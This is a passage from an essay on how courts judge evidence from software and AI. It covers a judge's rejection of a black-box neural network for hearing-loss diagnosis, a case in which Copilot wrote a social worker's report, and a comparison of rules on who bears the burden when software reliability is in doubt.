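Moore and his co-authors treated a positive result in one ear as enough for a diagnosis. By that standard, a positive result from the network was nearly four times as strong as one from the written rules. Requiring a positive result in both ears made the rules stronger evidence than the network, but the rules then missed about a quarter of the exposed men.

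Garnham rejected the network mainly because nobody could say why it had reached a particular diagnosis. Moore agreed under cross-examination that it was a black box, and that neither a surgeon nor the court could find out why it had given its answer about one of the claimants. A surgeon who had tried it said he had stopped using it because he couldn't challenge its results. Garnham thought accepting such a diagnosis would be "a complete dereliction of duty" unless the evidence showed the method was "entirely reliable in every case". He added that an appeal would be almost impossible, because the higher court couldn't test the reasoning either.

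Neither rM-NIHL nor any doctor is reliable in every case. The point about appeals is also weaker than it looks, because a higher court could review the evidence about the network's error rates, as the American draft would have trial judges do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) notes that the judgment did not analyse the question in much detail.

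A better argument for wanting an explanation is that it lets a doctor check the result against the man's history. If the written rules give a positive result because he hears high notes badly, she can check whether he already heard them badly when he enlisted, and discount the result if he did. A doctor who doesn't know what the network responded to can't tell whether it has already allowed for the man's earlier hearing. Garnham stressed that rM-NIHL was only a guideline, to use alongside the other medical evidence. The claimants said the same about the network, but Garnham held that it could not yet significantly support even a diagnosis a doctor had reached on other grounds.

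Garnham's strongest reason, which he described as additional, was that the network had learned to distinguish British men claiming compensation from German men with no known exposure to intense sound. Nobody had established that the claimants' hearing loss came from noise. Some might have been exaggerating, and the researchers had not matched the two groups for smoking, alcohol or social class, which are all weakly linked to hearing. The likelihood ratio of 10 therefore measured how well the network recognised a claimant, not whether noise had damaged his hearing. The studies behind rM-NIHL also compared exposed men with unexposed ones, so its figures may have a similar weakness, but a doctor can at least see what its rules test for.

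Garnham found this fault without understanding the network. He asked Moore what allowance he had made for claimants who weren't genuine, and Moore said none. When Moore pointed out that the network had identified nearly all the claimants as having noise damage, Garnham replied, "that is bootstraps, isn't it?", suggesting that the argument was circular.

### What a trial adds

Garnham had far more help than a councillor would have. Before the trial, two surgeons, one from each side, jointly wrote him an introduction to the science, and both answered his questions in open court. He then heard from 13 experts, and the hearing lasted just over nine weeks. The full bundle of scientific literature ran to more than 12,000 pages.

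This let him judge some of the arguments directly. The ministry's expert, Mark Lutman, preferred an older method that looks for a dip in the audiogram, where hearing is worse at around 4 kilohertz than at higher pitches. But gunfire can also damage hearing at 8 kilohertz, which makes the dip disappear. Asked how his method allowed for this, Lutman said, "It doesn't take it into account specifically." A layperson can see why that matters, and the admission was more convincing because Lutman had helped write the method. An AI debater has no reputation to lose, so it has no comparable reason to avoid conceding a point.

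Each side also accused the other's expert of bias, since Moore almost always worked for claimants and Lutman usually for defendants. Goldman counts possible bias as one kind of evidence about experts. Garnham decided that both were giving their honest opinions and chose between their methods on the merits.

A trial is less useful if the expert who answers the questions didn't write the report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes a 2026 family case, *Cornwall Council v M and F*, in which a social worker had Microsoft's Copilot write an entire report from her notes. She said the conclusions were her own, but two of her reports contained comments from Copilot, including one that called a version more likely to withstand cross-examination. The court had no objection to using AI for spelling or transcription. It gave her evidence little weight, partly because of how she had used AI and partly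 because the evidence lacked rigour. If an engineer signs the dam program's forty pages, the council should ask her to explain them aloud.

### Who pays for a mistake

The rules differ in what a court is expected to trust and in which side loses when nobody can establish whether the software was right.

| Rule | What the court mainly trusts | Who bears the cost of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (until 2000) | A person who says the computer was working | The side offering the output |
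| Presumption of reliability (since 2000) | The machine | The opponent, who has to find signs of a fault |
| Disclosure of known bugs (proposed in 2020) | The opponent's chance to challenge the machine | The side offering the output, which has to produce the records |
| Rule 702 | A human expert, after the trial judge has examined her methods | The side calling the expert |
| Rule 707 (2025 draft) | Evidence that the machine's method is reliable | The side offering the output |
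| Rule 707 (2026 draft) | Usually an expert, exceptionally validation alone | The side offering the output |
| *Abbott* | An explanation that the court can follow | The side relying on a machine that nobody can explain |

In a criminal trial, there is a strong case for making the prosecution show that the software is reliable. Courts already accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison, and presuming that a computer was working properly goes against that policy whenever a conviction depends on its output. The prosecution can also usually get the computer's records more easily than the defendant can.

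The choice is harder in a civil case, where wrongly refusing compensation may be as bad as wrongly awarding it. If a tool like MLP(18) were as accurate as its published figures suggest, excluding it would cause some injured people to lose claims they should have won. Under the 2026 American draft, they could still rely on it if they proved its accuracy with better data. Under *Abbott*, they would probably fail unless someone could explain the network, since no tool is likely to be right every time.

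A court can be strict about admitting a computer's output because it has a rule for deciding cases when the evidence falls short. If it excludes the output and little else remains, the side with the burden of proof loses, and the case is over. The council has no such rule, and the people living below the dam would be at risk while it waited for an explanation.
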